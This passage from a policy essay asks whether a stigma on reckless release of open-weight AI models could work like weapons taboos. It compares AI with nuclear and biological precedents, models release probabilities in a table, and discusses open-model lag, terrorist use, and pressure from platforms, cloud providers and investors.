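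People can still stigmatize careless conduct involving a useful technology, just as they condemn drunk driving without condemning cars. Police can measure drunkenness with a breath test, but testers have no equally quick and settled way to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

The companies that build leading models are also widely admired. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points, including military value, ease of inspection and cost of entry, and concludes that AI is the hardest case on all eight. He argues that developing gas or germ weapons damages a government's reputation, while a company or country that leads in AI gains prestige, so restraint looks like weakness.

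Dasdan's table rates the reputational damage from nuclear weapons as high, but his text describes a mixture of stigma and prestige, which fits the history better. Crowds in India and Pakistan celebrated their countries' nuclear tests in 1998. A government can be proud of having the bomb and still expect disgrace for using it, so admiration for building AI does not rule out a stigma on releasing it recklessly.

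A government can gain prestige from a bomb without exploding it, while an open-weight developer wins most of its admirers by releasing models. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away subscribers after it launched Kimi K3. A campaign to stigmatize reckless release would need people to admire a careful release more than a fast one.

Z.AI's recent releases are a small sign that this is possible. The company published no safety framework for its GLM-5.2 model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But it delayed releasing the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for safety work, Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.AI may have done this because of regulators or customers, but it evidently did not expect a short delay to ruin its reputation.

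### Copies that nobody can recall

Some researchers want to control advanced AI chips the way governments control uranium. Hatz notes that even advocates of this approach see a problem, because the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Once weights are released, a group without the chips to train a model can download one that somebody else trained.

A release is also harder to undo when the software can be copied freely. A weapons taboo is partly meant to make violators stop. The United States destroyed its germ weapons, and Syria gave up its declared chemical arsenal under pressure. A developer who regrets releasing a model can promise to be more careful next time, but copies stay in circulation. Shaming a developer after a release therefore achieves little beyond warning others.

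That warning may not work well either. Once one company has published a model with a dangerous capability, the next can say that its own release adds almost nothing to the risk. Other governments could not make that argument about chemical weapons after Iraq gassed Iranian troops, because another gas attack would still do additional harm.

### Biology is closer than the bomb

Biological weapons pose some of the same problems. Germs also have peaceful uses, which is why the Biological Weapons Convention restricts them according to their purpose. Germ laboratories are cheaper than nuclear programs and easier to hide. Germs also multiply, so a thief needs only a small sample.

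Dasdan makes AI look more exceptional than it is by grouping chemical and biological weapons together and saying both have observable facilities. That may be true of a nerve gas factory, but the Soviet Union hid the size of its germ weapons program. He also thinks outsiders could never verify limits on AI software. That is a serious problem for a ban on building models, but a much smaller one for a norm about public release.

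Publishing dangerous biological research is the closest precedent for publishing model weights. The two teams that made bird flu spread between ferrets submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature* in 2011. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. In 2012 the board reversed itself, and both papers appeared with their methods. Supporters argued that other scientists needed the information to prepare for a pandemic, and defenders of open weights make a similar argument today. The critics won a pause in the research, but publishing did not make the scientists outcasts.

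Biology has had a protection that software lacks, because people need practice to use what they read. Even Soviet virologists needed practice to work with smallpox. AI may weaken this protection. A December 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, found that current models could guide users through technical processes involved in making biological weapons. But even good guidance does not give a beginner practical experience, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which cites the study, treats the effect on biological terrorism as especially uncertain.

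### One release is enough

The taboo on gas weapons does some good even when a few governments defy it, because each government that complies spares its enemies from gas attacks. But under a norm against reckless AI release, one developer can undo the restraint of all the others by making a dangerous model available to everyone.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 developers could build a model with a certain dangerous capability, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of publishing it in any given year. Each developer then has a 95 percent chance of holding back for a year, and the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The chance of at least one release that year is therefore about 64 percent, and the expected wait for the first release is 1/0.64, or about 1.6 years.

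If a stigma cuts each developer's yearly chance of releasing the model to 1 percent, and 20 developers can build it, the yearly chance of a release falls to about 18 percent and the expected wait rises to 5.5 years. If 200 developers can build it, the chance of a release within a year is 87 percent even with the same stigma.

| Able developers | Yearly chance that each one releases | Chance of at least one release in a year | Expected wait |
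|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 percent | 64 percent | 1.6 years |
| 20 | 1 percent | 18 percent | 5.5 years |
| 200 | 1 percent | 87 percent | 1.2 years |
| 20, one of them defiant | 1 percent for 19, 30 percent for one | 42 percent | 2.4 years |

With 200 developers, a stigma would have to cut each one's chance to about 0.1 percent to bring the yearly risk back down to 18 percent. No weapons taboo has clearly worked that well on every government that had the weapon.

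The last row of the table is probably the most realistic, because shame affects some companies more than others. If the stigma also failed to influence the other 19 developers and each had a 5 percent chance, the yearly risk would be 74 percent instead of 42. Persuading them is therefore worthwhile, but most of the remaining risk comes from the defiant company.

Developers also do not decide independently, because they watch one another and respond to the same laws, customers and scandals. If all 20 always made the same choice, the yearly chance of a release would be only 5 percent. Real developers fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. Imitation could help a campaign, as long as nobody releases first.

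### How far behind, and how cheap?

The number of developers to persuade depends on how quickly and cheaply others catch up with the leaders. For now, that number is small. In recent data from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, most of the strongest open models came from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In October the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight models*. In July AISI had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag has grown since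 July.

These estimates may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, which may explain the difference. The estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

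The costs of training and using a model affect a stigma differently. As training gets cheaper, there are more developers who might publish a model, and once one is published, cheaper use lets more people do damage with it.

Training a leading model still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but matching an older one costs much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was trained with less than a tenth as many and scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. The GPT-5 figure is speculative and computing is only part of the expense, but a company that follows the leaders can evidently save a great deal.

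AISI's hacking tests show how cheap it has become to use a model. One long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the attack as Opus 4.5, but it was also cheaper on shorter tasks that both models always solved, at 28 cents per task compared with $12.50.

The largest open models are too big to run on a home computer, which limits some users, but not for long. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year.

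### What a delay is worth

A stigma that only delays a release may still be valuable, because defenders can use the time. In the example with 20 developers, defenders gain almost four more years. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

Defenders used some of that time in 2026. In early November Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that AI was helping major technology companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, with hundreds fixed in a single update. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the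 rise in AI-assisted attacks.

A software fix protects people only after they install it, and until then it can help attackers by revealing the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Z.AI's more careful release of the model had not removed this capability.

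David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet mature. If he is right that the disadvantage is temporary, delaying release until it has passed would be especially valuable. There is less reason for optimism in biology, because governments could use a four-year delay to improve ventilation, disease surveillance and vaccine production, but those that did little would be no safer at the end.

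The number of capable developers would also grow during the delay. The expected wait of 5.5 years assumes there are still only 20 in the fifth year. If their number doubled every year, the stigma would lengthen the expected wait only from 1.4 to 2.7 years, so defenders would gain a little over a year instead of almost four. Eventually so many people might be able to train such a model that public releases would hardly matter.

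Delay also keeps a useful model from researchers and businesses. A short delay while defenders fix the software flaws that the model can find is easy to justify, but an indefinite delay requires confidence that the model's danger outweighs all its benefits.

### Groups that do not want to be respectable

Some people want to cause mass harm and don't care whether governments or scientists despise them. In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The sect had recruited trained scientists and had also tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but those attempts failed because of technical mistakes, not moral doubts. Its leaders denied the sarin attack, but they may have done so because they feared the police rather than the stigma.

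Al-Qaeda rejected the taboo openly. In 1998 Osama bin Laden said acquiring weapons of mass destruction to defend Muslims was a religious duty. Islamic State later used chemical weapons, and international investigators found it responsible for a 2015 mustard gas attack on the Syrian town of Marea.

These groups do have moral rules, and they worry about their standing, though mainly among their own supporters and rivals. Broekaert and Clarke explain in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that such groups generally treat technology as morally neutral, even when an enemy invented it. In 2024, Islamic State supporters argued about whether they could use AI trained on unbelievers' data. They later blurred the face of an AI-generated newsreader, apparently to respect a prohibition on imitating living beings.

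In June 2025 the magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch declared that using AI was a personal duty for every Muslim. It soon withdrew the claim, and some researchers think it did so because other jihadist groups ridiculed it. So even Islamic State may respond to mockery, but only from people whose opinion it values. A campaign by Western scientists against reckless release would not have that influence.

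Its use of AI has been shallow so far. Supporters have mostly made propaganda and translated texts, and one of the magazine's suggestions was to ask a chatbot for modest fashion business ideas. Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately increases the more likely harms. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

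*Guardrails Under Test* accepts the skeptics' point that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get, but argues that an open model without safeguards is such a tool, and that no company can monitor its use on a private computer. Both may be right, because the skeptics describe what terrorists do now, while the paper is concerned with what they could do with better models. A lack of skill has limited these groups before. Islamic State's car bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017 because so many of its engineers had died. A model that could replace some of that expertise would be most valuable to a group that had lost its experts.

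No terrorist group is known to have trained a leading model. For now, these groups depend on models that other people build and distribute, and many of those people care about their reputations.

### Platforms, cloud companies and investors

A stigma might therefore work through the companies that distribute, run and pay for models. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* lists distributors, developers and governments among those whose mistakes could contribute to such an attack.

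Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which shows that a platform can act against an offensive model. But a useful model with weak safeguards is a harder case. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in its tests and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Hugging Face relied on that model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more.

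Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that Delangue's argument was overstated, according to The Next Web. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, and concluded that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

A platform could refuse to list a powerful new model without a report from outside testers, but it would have to do so before the first download. The rule would be easy to apply, but a developer could publish the files on its own website or use another platform, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China. The major platforms would need to adopt the rule together, though there are far fewer of them to persuade than there are developers.

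Cloud companies can act at a later stage than platforms, because most users of the largest open models rent hardware or pay a company to run the model for them. *Guardrails Under Test* proposes that such companies have safety obligations too. They could refuse to run versions without safeguards and watch for customers planning attacks, which would restore some of the control a developer gives up when it publishes weights.

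This would help only while the model is too large to run on private computers, perhaps for about a year if Epoch AI's finding continues to hold. A company in a permissive country could also sell access to anyone, and the illegal resellers the NCSC describes show that a market already exists.

Investors have more influence than cloud companies before a release, because a start-up needs money for its next training run. They could require outside tests, as the National Institutes of Health made laboratory safety rules a condition of its grants in 1976. But they have shown little sign of wanting to. Stability AI and xAI both raised large sums even though people misused their image generators. A fund that insisted on testing might also lose a promising company to a fund that did not.

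Employers could refuse to hire people who had led a reckless release, which would be a serious penalty for researchers who hope to move to a better-known laboratory. But today, helping to build and publish a powerful model probably makes a researcher more attractive to employers, so an employer that refused would have to give up a talented candidate. A norm among employers is more likely to begin with protecting people who refuse to take part, for example by promising to hire an engineer who resigned because a company skipped its tests.
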